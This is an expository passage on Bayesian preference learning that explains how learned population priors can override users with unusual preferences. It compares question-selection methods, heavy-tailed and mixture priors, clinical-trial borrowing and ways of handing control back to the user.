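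The robot could help with each new task after five demonstrations. For pouring, its help significantly reduced key presses and wasted movement compared with no help. For the simpler task of reaching the new target, it reduced key presses but did not make the path more accurate. Participants rated every method low on the unknown tasks, except the system after it had learned them.

The older method did better on one measure, smoothness of movement in the pouring task, apparently because it forced people toward the wrong goal and kept them from pouring. If smoothness had been the only measure, the robot that overrode its user would have scored higher.

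Zurek and colleagues note that a very clumsy person with a known goal could look like someone with a new one, so low confidence doesn't distinguish Ben from Nadia. Confidence can still distinguish Ruth from both of them if the model has other comparisons to judge by and estimates confidence for each candidate preference without weighting by the prior. If Ruth is consistent, one of the available preferences fits her choices well, even though the prior assigns it a very low probability.

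### Questions that tell the explanations apart

Further questions can separate the three people if the system chooses them for that purpose.

| Question | Ruth (rare preference) | Ben (careless) | Nadia (missing feature) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pair again, in reverse order | Usually the same answer | Same answer half the time | Usually the same answer |
| A correct answer against a wrong one | Correct | Correct half the time | Correct |
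| Detailed against concise, no tables | Usually concise | No pattern | Usually detailed |
| Equally long answers, one with a table | No pattern | No pattern | Almost always the one without |

Asking about the same pair twice is the most direct test for errors, but a single repeat is weak evidence. In the two-type population, careful users give the same answer twice 68% of the time and careless ones 50%, so a matching answer raises the odds that a user is careful by a factor of only 1.36. People may also remember what they chose and repeat it. And a person who consistently misreads the question, for example by picking the answer they like least, would still give matching answers.

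Questions whose answer nearly everyone agrees on can work better. Suppose careful users choose a correct answer over a wrong one 95% of the time and careless users 50%. If the person who chose B five times gets three such questions right, the probability that they want B rises from 47% to 80%. Although none of the three questions is about A or B, they change the conclusion because they rule out most of the careless users.

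A developer can also ask people to review their choices. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators judged how pairs of sentences relate and explained their labels, then reviewed their own and each other's explanations. Agreement (where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after they checked their own labels, and to 0.69 after they checked one another's. For someone like Ruth, self-review is safer than peer review, since peers may reject an unusual judgement simply because they don't share it.

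To find a rare preference, the system has to ask questions whose answers the prior already predicts with high confidence, such as whether the user prefers detailed or concise answers. One surprising choice is weak evidence, but if a user makes several consistent ones and answers the control questions correctly, carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

To detect Nadia's dislike of tables, we need to show her pairs of answers that the reward model scores alike but that differ in something else, such as whether they include a table. She would choose the answer without a table 95% of the time, while a model that measures only length predicts 50%. Over six such pairs, the probability that she would reject the table every time is about 3 in 4, compared with 1 in 64 for someone who didn't care about tables. But someone has to think of testing for tables first, or show her pairs varied enough to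 include them.

### Why the most informative question can miss the problem

Many systems choose questions by expected information gain, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about the user's preference. Uncertainty here means entropy, measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. If H(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer with probability p,

expected information = H(predicted answer) − average of H(answer, given the preference)

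In the two-type population without careless users, the model gives a new user a 79.4% chance of choosing A. The entropy of that choice is 0.734 bits, and 0.722 bits would remain even if the user's preference were known, because people err 20% of the time. Asking the user to choose between A and B therefore yields 0.012 bits of information about the preference. An equally reliable question on which people's preferences are evenly split yields 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits, more than 20 times as much.

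The system will ask about the evenly split matter first and keep asking until the expected information from another such question falls below 0.012 bits. That happens only when one side is four answers ahead, which takes between six and seven questions on average. With two evenly split matters, the system needs at least eight answers before it asks about A or B, so it will never ask a user who gives only five about either one.

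If the prior is right, this order makes sense, because the system can nearly always predict whether a new user wants A or B. But suppose that 20% of new users want B, rather than 1%. The question would then be worth 0.182 bits, 15 times what the system calculates. The wrong prior makes the question look useless, so the system never collects the answers that would show the prior is wrong. A conflict check doesn't help, because it can only flag feedback that someone has given.

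ANOLE, an algorithm from Ren and colleagues built for fast adaptation, allows ten questions and assumes that at most two answers are wrong. For each candidate preference, it counts the patterns of right and wrong answers that are still possible within that limit. Before the first question, each candidate has 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 patterns, covering zero, one or two mistakes. If every question halves the total count across candidates, ten questions can reduce a total of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1. The pool therefore holds 18 candidates (1,024/56, rounded down), with a starting total of 1,008.

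Before each question, ANOLE samples 100 pairs of behaviours and picks the pair whose less helpful answer would leave the smallest total. A pair that splits the candidates nine against nine leaves a total of 504 whichever answer the user gives. A pair on which all 18 candidates agree leaves 828 if the user gives the expected answer. ANOLE therefore skips such pairs whenever a better split is available, although only they could show that the user resembles none of the candidates.

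The candidates come from a distribution fitted to the training tasks, which keeps the robot to behaviour it has practised. If 1% of training tasks were of type B, a pool of 18 candidates would contain no B 83% of the time. In such a pool, if a question about A or B came up, an answer of B would count as a mistake against every candidate equally, so their ranking would not change.

ANOLE handles ordinary mistakes well. When Ren and colleagues flipped 20% of the simulated answers, its performance fell much less than that of a plain binary search. In a test with human feedback, the error rate was 6.2%, which they could measure because they had told the participant which goal to pursue. When people follow their own preferences, a mistaken answer looks the same as one that reflects a preference outside the pool. At a 6.2% error rate, a user whose preference is in the pool would make more than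 two mistakes in ten answers only about 2% of the time. If even the best candidate conflicts with three or more answers, that could therefore serve as a warning that the user's preference may be outside the pool, but ANOLE returns the candidate anyway.

More recent systems use similar rules. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) picks the questions that best reveal which training user a newcomer resembles, so its only hypotheses are the preferences of earlier users. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) learns the structure of a population's preferences and selects questions by information gain or uncertainty. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot has a flat prior for some features and a narrow prior for others, and it automatically asks mostly about the features with flat priors. This saves effort if the narrow priors are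 right. If Ruth is unusual in a feature that the prior treats as settled, the robot is unlikely to ask her about it.

### Choosing questions when the model may be wrong

In simulations, questions chosen for their expected information can lead to worse predictions than random ones. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) simulated people who accepted or refused 200 gambles, each with one possible gain and one possible loss. The learner assumed expected utility theory, in which people weigh the value of each outcome by its probability. When this assumption was true, chosen and random questions led to almost equally good predictions after 100 questions, but the chosen ones reached that accuracy sooner. When the simulated people instead followed cumulative prospect theory, which also allows for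 distorted probabilities, the chosen questions led to systematically worse predictions than random ones.

Both methods used the same wrong model. The chosen questions did more harm because they covered an unrepresentative part of the range, and a wrong model that fits one part well may fail elsewhere. This case is closer to Nadia's than to Ruth's because no setting of the learner's parameters could reproduce the simulated preferences.

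Overestimating the noise in people's choices reduced the damage. In a simpler experiment with curves, most of this benefit came from less confident predictions and very little from asking different questions. The drawback for Ruth is that assuming more noise also gives her answers less weight. Sloman and colleagues also suggest adding exploratory questions that the information criterion would not have picked.

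Some methods choose questions that remain useful in the worst case. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) assumes an opponent who can distort the model within a fixed limit. The best response includes a modified Bayes' rule that raises the likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1 and leaves the prior unchanged. As in the power-scaling example, this moves Ruth's estimate further from her true value. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) replaces the likelihood with a more robust measure of fit, which tends to do better than the standard method when the model is wrong. Giving the data less weight makes sense when the choice model is suspect, but it is the wrong correction when the prior is mistaken.

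In *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets*, Go and Isaac (2022) give an example in which the better of two blood tests depends on the prior. The first test almost never misses the illness but gives false alarms half the time. The second is wrong about 18% of the time, whether or not the patient is ill. The tests are equally informative if the patient has a 50% chance of being ill, but the first is more informative above 50% and the second below it. A cautious doctor who isn't sure of the 50% should choose the second test, because its value depends less on the prior.

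Their method ranks questions by the least information they would yield under any prior close to the original. This caution leads it to undervalue questions about rare preferences. A slightly different prior could put the share of B users at zero, and asking whether a user wants A or B would then yield no information. A change of the same size, measured by KL divergence, lowers the value of the evenly split question only from 0.278 to 0.273 bits. Even the most favourable prior within that distance puts B users at about 2.7% and the value of asking about them at 0.031 bits. The method also excludes any preference that has zero probability under the original prior, so it can't help Nadia.

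The criterion has to change if the aim is to find out whether the model is wrong. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) separates experiments that learn efficiently from those whose results hold up if the model is imperfect and those that would detect its failure. We can apply this idea to the two-type population by asking whether a user comes from the learned prior or from a rival prior in which half of users want B. The ranking of the two questions then reverses. If the priors start out equally plausible, a question about A or B yields 0.070 bits about which prior is right, while the evenly split question yields none because both priors predict the same answer.

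*GUIDE* (2026), a system that infers people's priorities to recommend decisions, takes the simpler precaution of withholding population priors during an initial discovery phase. Those priors would steer its questions toward what matters to the average person before the user's own concerns have come up. Withholding them would give Ruth an early chance to answer a question about length. For Nadia, a neutral prior over length is not enough. If a model measures only length, the expected information gain from comparing two equally long answers, one with a table, is zero, so she will see that pair only by chance or because a developer included it.

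## What should the system do once it finds a conflict?

The system could widen the prior, but if the prior is a bell curve, this gives more weight to every user's data, whatever their ratings are. Raising the standard deviation from 0.5 to 3 would lower Ruth's estimate after four ratings from 1.4 to −0.7. But a typical user whose four ratings happen to average 3 would get an estimate of 2.9 instead of 2.2, and most of that change is noise.

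### Priors with heavier tails

A heavy-tailed prior is narrow in the middle but gives distant preferences much more probability than a bell curve does. Let y be the average rating, v its sampling variance and p(w) the prior. The most probable preference w satisfies

w − y = v × (slope of log p at w)

How far the prior pulls the estimate away from the user's own ratings depends on the slope of the log prior. With a bell-curve prior, the slope grows in proportion to the distance from the mean, so the pull has no limit. With a double-exponential prior, the slope is equally steep at every distance, which caps the pull. With a Cauchy prior, the slope rises and then falls back toward zero, so the prior has almost no effect on a user who is far enough from the center.

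The table shows estimates after four ratings. The learned, double-exponential and Cauchy priors have the same centre, and each puts half of all users within 0.34 of it.

| Prior | Ruth (ratings average −1) | Typical user (ratings average 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, standard deviation 0.5 | 1.40 | 2.20 |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 3 | −0.70 | 2.90 |
| Double-exponential | 0.83 | 2.26 |
| Cauchy | 0.15 | 2.26 |

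The Cauchy prior moves Ruth's estimate by 1.25 and the typical user's by only 0.06.

Efron and Morris tried a cap, which they called "limited translation", on their baseball predictions. It works much like the double-exponential prior. Suppose a developer keeps the learned prior but never lets it shift an estimate by more than 1 point, which is one standard error with four ratings. Ruth's estimate is then 0, and the typical user's stays at 2.2. With this cap, a user's expected squared error is at most twice what it would be from their ratings alone, however unusual the user is.

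### The Clemente problem

Efron called the question of how to protect exceptional cases from too much shrinkage the "Clemente problem". In *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, Pericchi and Pérez (2011) reanalyzed the 18 baseball players and changed only the shape of the prior. The value to estimate for Clemente was the .346 batting average he went on to hit.

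| Prior | Prediction for Clemente | Mean squared error, all 18 players (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | .290 | 1.196 |
| Double-exponential | .304 | 1.187 |
| Cauchy | .314 | 1.137 |
| None (each player's own average) | .400 | 4.184 |

The Cauchy prior reduced Clemente's error from 56 points to 32 and the average squared error by 5%. But in the published predictions, it was closer than the bell curve for only five players and further off for 11, with two ties. Clemente's improvement accounts for the whole gain, since the total error of the other 17 rose.

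The Cauchy prior made predictions worse for players whose extreme starts turned out to be luck. Frank Howard started at .356 and then hit .276, but the Cauchy prior raised his prediction from .282 to .291. It lowered Munson's from .245 to .238, further from the .316 he went on to hit. A heavy-tailed prior gives more weight to every extreme start, so it helps only if enough of them reflect real ability. We can't tell how often they do from one season with only one player like Clemente, whose extreme start was real.

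Pericchi and Pérez also show that changing the prior can be equivalent to changing how much each error matters. If an error about a user with preference w counts h(w) times, the best estimate is

average of h(w) × w / average of h(w)

where both averages are over the posterior. This is the ordinary estimate under a prior multiplied by h(w). A developer could therefore keep the bell curve, count errors about unusual users more heavily, and get the same estimate as with a Cauchy prior. In the rating example, an error about Ruth would have to count about 800,000 times as much as one about a user at the mean. It is hard to defend such a weight as a judgement about harm. It is much easier to defend the view that a bell curve fitted to earlier users gives people like Ruth far too little probability.

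### Mixing the learned prior with a wide one

A mixture prior allows for the possibility that the learned prior does not apply to this user. Suppose the developer gives 90% of the probability to the learned prior and 10% to a bell curve with the same mean, 2, and a standard deviation of 3. Bayes' rule then updates both the estimate within each component and the component's weight.

After Ruth's four ratings, the first component gives 1.4 and the second −0.7. The learned prior assigned her average a probability density of 0.0097, while the wide component assigned it 0.080, about eight times as much. The new weight of the learned prior is therefore

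0.9 × 0.0097 / (0.9 × 0.0097 + 0.1 × 0.080) ≈ 0.52

and the combined estimate is 0.52 × 1.4 + 0.48 × (−0.7), or about 0.40. If she gives four more ratings with the same average, the weight of the learned prior falls to 0.11.

| | Learned prior alone | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, four ratings averaging −1 | 1.40 | 0.40 |
| Ruth, eight ratings averaging −1 | 1.00 | −0.63 |
| Typical user, four ratings averaging 3 | 2.20 | 2.24 |

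Ruth's estimate turns negative at the sixth rating instead of the 33rd. The change barely affects the typical user, whose ratings fit the learned prior and raise its weight to 0.95.

With either-or choices, five answers can reverse the model's prediction under the mixture, which never happened under the learned prior alone. On the original reward-gap scale, with a 10% component that has a standard deviation of 3, the predicted chance that Ruth will pick the detailed answer after four concise choices out of five is 52%, compared with just over 60% under the learned prior. After five concise choices, it is 18%, compared with 57%.

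The next table shows the expected squared error after four ratings, averaged over the ratings a user might give. The widened bell curve has a standard deviation of 1.07, chosen so that it gives Ruth the same estimate as the mixture when her ratings average −1.

| Method | Users drawn from the learned prior | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Learned prior | 0.20 | 5.8 |
| Widened bell curve | 0.34 | 2.2 |
| Learned prior, pull capped at 1 point | 0.29 | 1.9 |
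| Mixture | 0.23 | 2.8 |
| Ratings alone | 1.00 | 1.0 |

The mixture halves Ruth's error and raises ordinary users' error the least of the three compromises. It lowers the average error across all users once about 1.1% of them are like Ruth. Below that share, the small increase in error for ordinary users outweighs the improvement for users like her, and a developer would need to give large errors extra weight to justify using the mixture.

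### Choosing the wide component

In *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2024) examined how the wide component's centre, width, shape and weight affect the results. They warn against making it very wide, though this may seem the most cautious choice. A very wide component assigns little probability to any particular data, so the learned prior dominates even when it fits the data poorly. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox. If the second component in Ruth's mixture had a standard deviation of 30 instead of 3, her estimate after four ratings would be 1.09. At 300 it would be 1.36, almost the same as without the mixture.

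A common default is to give the wide component as much information as one observation. For Ruth that means a standard deviation of 2, the noise in a single rating, which gives an estimate of 0.59. Weru and colleagues found that even this default can work badly when there is little data. A bell-curve component centred on the old mean still pulls the estimate towards that mean in proportion to the distance between the mean and the new data, so the error has no upper limit as the conflict grows. In Ruth's mixture, the wide component's estimate always falls short of the new data by a tenth of that distance, which is 0.3 points for her but would be 3 points for someone ten times as far out. Weru and colleagues recommend using a heavy-tailed component, such as a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, or moving the wide component's centre to the average of the new data.

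Ruth's estimate also depends on the weight given to the wide component. It is 1.24 with a weight of 1% and −0.47 with 50%. According to Weru and colleagues, if a developer is unsure of the weight and gives it a distribution, the estimate is the same as if the weight were fixed at that distribution's mean. For a reward model, a better rough guide to the weight is the share of held-out users whose feedback the learned prior predicts much worse than a wide prior does.

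After a conflict, the posterior can have two peaks. Ruth's peaks are at 1.4 and −0.7, and the combined estimate of 0.40 is close to the lowest point between them, at about 0.3. That estimate minimises expected squared error, but a system that used it to write answers of middling length would be following a preference that neither component supports. The mixture gives a 37% chance that she prefers concise answers, compared with 0.1% under the learned prior alone. Weru and colleagues treat strong double peaks as a sign that the conflict is unresolved, and that is a good reason for a personalised system to ask another question.

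### Borrowing from earlier patients

The same problem arises in drug trials. A new trial needs a control group, but researchers often know from earlier trials how patients on a placebo fare. Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors in Clinical Trials with Historical Control Information*, proposed the mixture as a way to use those earlier results. The first component is a prediction for the new trial's control group, taken from a meta-analysis of the old ones that allows for differences between trials. The second is a vague prior, in case the old trials are irrelevant.

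Weber, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools*, describe a trial of the drug secukinumab for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. Eight earlier trials had given placebos to more than 500 such patients, about a quarter of whom improved. The researchers turned these results into a prior equivalent to data from 43 placebo patients, 11 of whom improved. This let them give the drug to 24 people and a placebo to only six, whereas a traditional design would have had 24 in each group (Schmidli and Weber, 2018). Fifteen of the 24 people on the drug improved, as did one of the six on the placebo, which met the trial's criterion for success.

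One of the six placebo patients improved, which fits the earlier trials well. If five had improved, the original prior would have overridden the new data as it overrides Ruth, giving an estimated placebo response of 33% despite an observed rate of 83%. A mixture prior with 10% of its weight on a flat prior would have given 61%. With the actual result, both priors would have given about 25%.

Borrowing has a drawback in clinical trials as well. Weru and colleagues simulated a trial with 20 patients in each group and 15 earlier controls. They compared the power of a test that borrowed, meaning its chance of detecting a drug that works, with that of a test that didn't borrow but had the same maximum rate of false positives. Borrowing raised the power by up to 9.8 percentage points if the true difference between the old and new control groups was at most 0.1 standard deviations, but by at most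 0.8 points if the difference could be as large as 0.5. No method of borrowing improves results for every possible difference between the groups, just as no prior improves the estimate for every user.

### Does this use the data twice?

Adjusting a prior after seeing the data can count the same evidence twice. Suppose the system notices Ruth's conflict and moves the centre of the learned prior from 2 to −1, the average of her ratings, without changing its width. Her estimate becomes −1, with a 95% interval from about −1.9 to −0.1. That interval is as narrow as 20 ratings would justify, but she gave only four, which the system used both to set the prior and to update it. An ordinary user whose four ratings happened to be unrepresentative would get a wrong estimate with an equally narrow interval.

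A mixture avoids this because the developer chooses both components and their weights before the user gives any feedback. The learned prior's weight still changes from 0.90 to 0.52, but Bayes' rule updates it like any other belief. *Bayesian leveraging of historical control data for a clinical trial* (2019) notes that in trials, starting weights fixed in advance still adapt to how similar the new data are to the old. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) interprets the components as two competing models, one that borrows from history and one that ignores it. Under that interpretation, the new data shift weight between two hypotheses that were there from the start. The same defence applies to Cauchy priors and capped shrinkage, but not to Weru and colleagues' option of centring the wide component on the new data. They acknowledge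 that this uses the data twice, though they saw no serious problems from it in their simulations.

Regulators want the choice made in advance. Draft guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, says a prespecified prior is critical for every Bayesian analysis. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) adds that sponsors should evaluate beforehand how a design will perform, often by simulation. The developer of a reward model could do the same by simulating users like Ruth before launch.

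Another approach is to prepare a series of increasingly weak priors and move to the next one only if the current one conflicts with the data. Nott and colleagues credit the idea to Evans and Jang, who define a weaker prior by how much less often it would produce conflicts, for example half as often. Suppose the priors in the rating example have standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 2. Ruth's four ratings give p-values of 0.007, 0.03 and 0.18, so at the 5% level the system stops at the third prior and estimates −0.4. The choice of prior still depends on the data, but much less than moving the centre does. A drawback is that the estimate jumps at each threshold. It drops from 1.56 to 0.90 as a user's average falls past −0.19, whereas a mixture's estimate changes smoothly.

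Nott and colleagues also argue that the right response depends on why the conflict arose. In their example, a conflict leads researchers to discover that someone misreported the earlier experiment behind the prior. Correcting the prior is then clearly legitimate, even though the new data prompted them to look for the error. Similarly, if many of a reward model's new users trigger the check, the developer should look for errors in the earlier users' data before adjusting anything for individuals.

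### Where heavy tails fail

Gagnon (2023), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, worked out when heavy tails remove a conflict in a model with many weights. With a bell-curve prior and bell-curve errors, a conflict leaves the estimate between the prior and the data, where it agrees with neither. He compared three replacements for the prior:

- A Student t prior largely discards a centre that is far from the data, but it leaves a trace that makes the remaining estimates slightly less certain.
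- A prior that follows the bell curve in the middle and has even heavier tails outside discards a wrong centre completely.
- A prior that follows the bell curve in the middle and then stays flat forever also copes with a prior that is far too narrow, which defeats the other two.

If earlier users were nearly identical, with a standard deviation of 0.05, a Cauchy prior matched to them would give Ruth an estimate of 1.34 after four ratings, compared with the earlier 0.15. That is better than the 1.99 from an equally narrow bell curve, but it still has the wrong sign.

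The flat-tailed prior solves this, but its total probability is infinite, so it needs at least as many observations as there are weights. A system that fits two weights could use it after a few ratings, but one that fits 4,096 weights to five answers could not. Gagnon's guarantee for the second prior similarly requires at least p − 1 + 2c observations, where p is the number of weights and c is the number with a misplaced centre. With one conflict, that is three observations for a two-weight model and 4,097 for a model with 4,096 weights. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and his proofs concern linear regression, not preference pairs. Still, it suggests applying heavy tails to a few interpretable preferences, such as length and tone, and not to thousands of features separately.

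Methods with shared reward functions could get a double-exponential prior by penalising the absolute size of a user's deviation from the population instead of its square. In latent-vector models, the developer can easily give distant user vectors more probability, but this may not work. The decoder was never trained on those vectors, so none of them may correspond to Ruth's taste.

Gagnon's analysis also assumes that the data are trustworthy. *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (Gagnon, 2025) makes the opposite assumption by putting the heavy tails on the errors instead of the prior, so the model discards outlying observations. If a developer combined heavy-tailed errors with a bell-curve prior, a sufficiently extreme user's ratings would look like mistakes and lose their influence. But a heavy-tailed prior gives Ben's random clicking more influence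 than the learned prior does. The system should therefore use the control questions to identify careless users before it changes the prior.

### Going back to the user

A system can also respond to a conflict by involving the person. After four ratings, the check at the 5% level would trigger this response for 79% of users like Ruth and 5% of ordinary users.

| Response | Cost to a typical user | Effect for Ruth |
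|---|---|---|
| Ask for four more ratings, keep the learned prior | Four more answers from the 5% flagged | Estimate moves from 1.40 to 1.00 |
| Ask for four more ratings, use the mixture | Four more answers from the 5% flagged, plus slightly noisier estimates | Estimate moves from 0.40 to −0.63 |
| Show the inferred preference | One question for the 5% flagged | Corrects the error if her reply overrides the prior |
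| Follow explicit instructions | None, unless the system asks for them | Works at once for wishes she can name |
| Offer both kinds of answer | An extra choice on each request for the 5% flagged | A concise answer is always available |

Asking for more ratings helps little unless the prior changes too. After four more ratings from Ruth, the system with the learned prior still clearly predicts that she prefers long answers, so she does twice the work and keeps getting long answers she doesn't want.

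The system can show the user the preference it inferred by asking something like "You seem to prefer detailed answers. Is that right?" This single question addresses the disputed point directly, but the system has to treat the reply differently from a rating. Suppose people answer this question correctly 95% of the time and Ruth says no. If the system merely adds her reply to the evidence, the probability that she likes detail under the learned prior falls only from 99.9% to 98%. Under the mixture, the same reply raises the probability that she prefers concise answers from 37% to 92%. The safest rule is to let a clear correction replace the inferred value. The system will occasionally obey a slip, but the user can reverse it later.

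Explicit instructions need no conflict check, so they also help the 21% of users like Ruth whom the check misses. They also suit Nadia, who can write "no tables", which a language model can follow even if the reward model has no feature for tables. However, the instruction has to be included in whatever step makes the final choice. If the chatbot writes several candidates and a reward model scores them without using the instruction, the longest one may still win. Instructions also fail for preferences that people can recognise but cannot describe.

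The most cautious response is to hand control back to the user. A chatbot could show a short and a long answer side by side until the user's choices make clear which they prefer. This would only briefly annoy a typical user flagged by mistake, because their next few choices would fit the prior. For Ruth, it removes the harm immediately, and each choice she makes gives the system another preference pair about the disputed preference.

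### What developers have tried

The evidence for heavy-tailed priors, capped shrinkage and mixtures comes from baseball, regression and drug trials. The personalised reward models of Eldagla and colleagues and of Bai and colleagues in effect use a bell-curve prior, so they share the weakness that Pericchi and Pérez describe. In meta-learning more broadly, *Reconciling meta-learning and continual learning with online mixtures of tasks* replaces MAML's single starting point with a mixture of several, for different kinds of task. This helps an unusual user only if their task resembles one of those kinds.

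Preference-learning systems often ask the user more questions, but systems such as ANOLE and *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* choose them to reduce uncertainty under the learned prior, not to resolve a conflict with it. *GUIDE* comes closer to addressing such a conflict by withholding the population prior at first.

Language models have done best so far when they work from explicit statements of preference. In *Personalized RewardBench*, the model that received users' actual criteria scored nearly perfectly, but that is an upper limit because real users rarely write out their criteria in full. *P-GenRM* and the most reliable method that Spohn and colleagues tested infer preferences and put them into words. A user could read and correct that text, unlike a list of 1,024 numbers.

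The clearest test of handing back control comes from robotics. Zurek and colleagues built a shared-control system that reduced its help when no known goal fitted a person's movements. Their robot could measure that fit continuously as the person steered. A chatbot gets at most a few judgements from the user, so it would have to decide on far weaker evidence. If it stepped back when it didn't need to, the user would only have to make an extra choice.
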